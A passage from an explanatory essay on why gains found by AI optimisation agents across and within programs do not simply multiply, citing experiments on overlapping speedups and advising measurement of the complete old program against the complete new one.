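The objection is much stronger when the searches cover different problems. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, training kernel and compiler rules don't duplicate one another. A company with hundreds of unoptimized programs could run a useful search on each, so it makes sense to judge its AI by the total yearly saving rather than by a typical find. But saving 1% on each of 109 different programs doesn't double the rate for any of them, and each saving has to be weighted by its program's share of the computing bill.

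### When gains overlap

Even the gains from different improvements to one program may not multiply, because two changes can remove the same waste. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×, a third less on a logarithmic scale. If savings of 1% overlapped to the same degree, it would take about 163 of them, not 109, to match a year of progress at 3×. This is only a rough guide, because most of the changes in those experiments were much larger than 1%.

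Patel and Han's results contain a similar gap. From 2019 to 2025, better recipes gave a 3.7× gain and better data 12×, which would multiply to 44×, but the joint gain of 1.57× a year amounts to only 15× over the period. Patel and Han still describe recipes and data as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Effects that add up in scores needn't multiply in compute, and some of the discrepancy may be noise.

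Karpathy's 20 changes, however, reportedly did add up, perhaps because the agent tested each new change on top of the ones it had already kept. Changes can also strengthen each other. In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 found pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but improved it together. After adding an improvement, the strongest models also checked whether the earlier ones still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two parts that had produced its previous record, because a new one had made them useless.

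Oliaro and colleagues found that agents' kernels can even break one another. To estimate what a year of AI-discovered improvements is worth, a company should therefore time the complete old program against the complete new one and use that single speedup in the formula, instead of the product of the announced gains.
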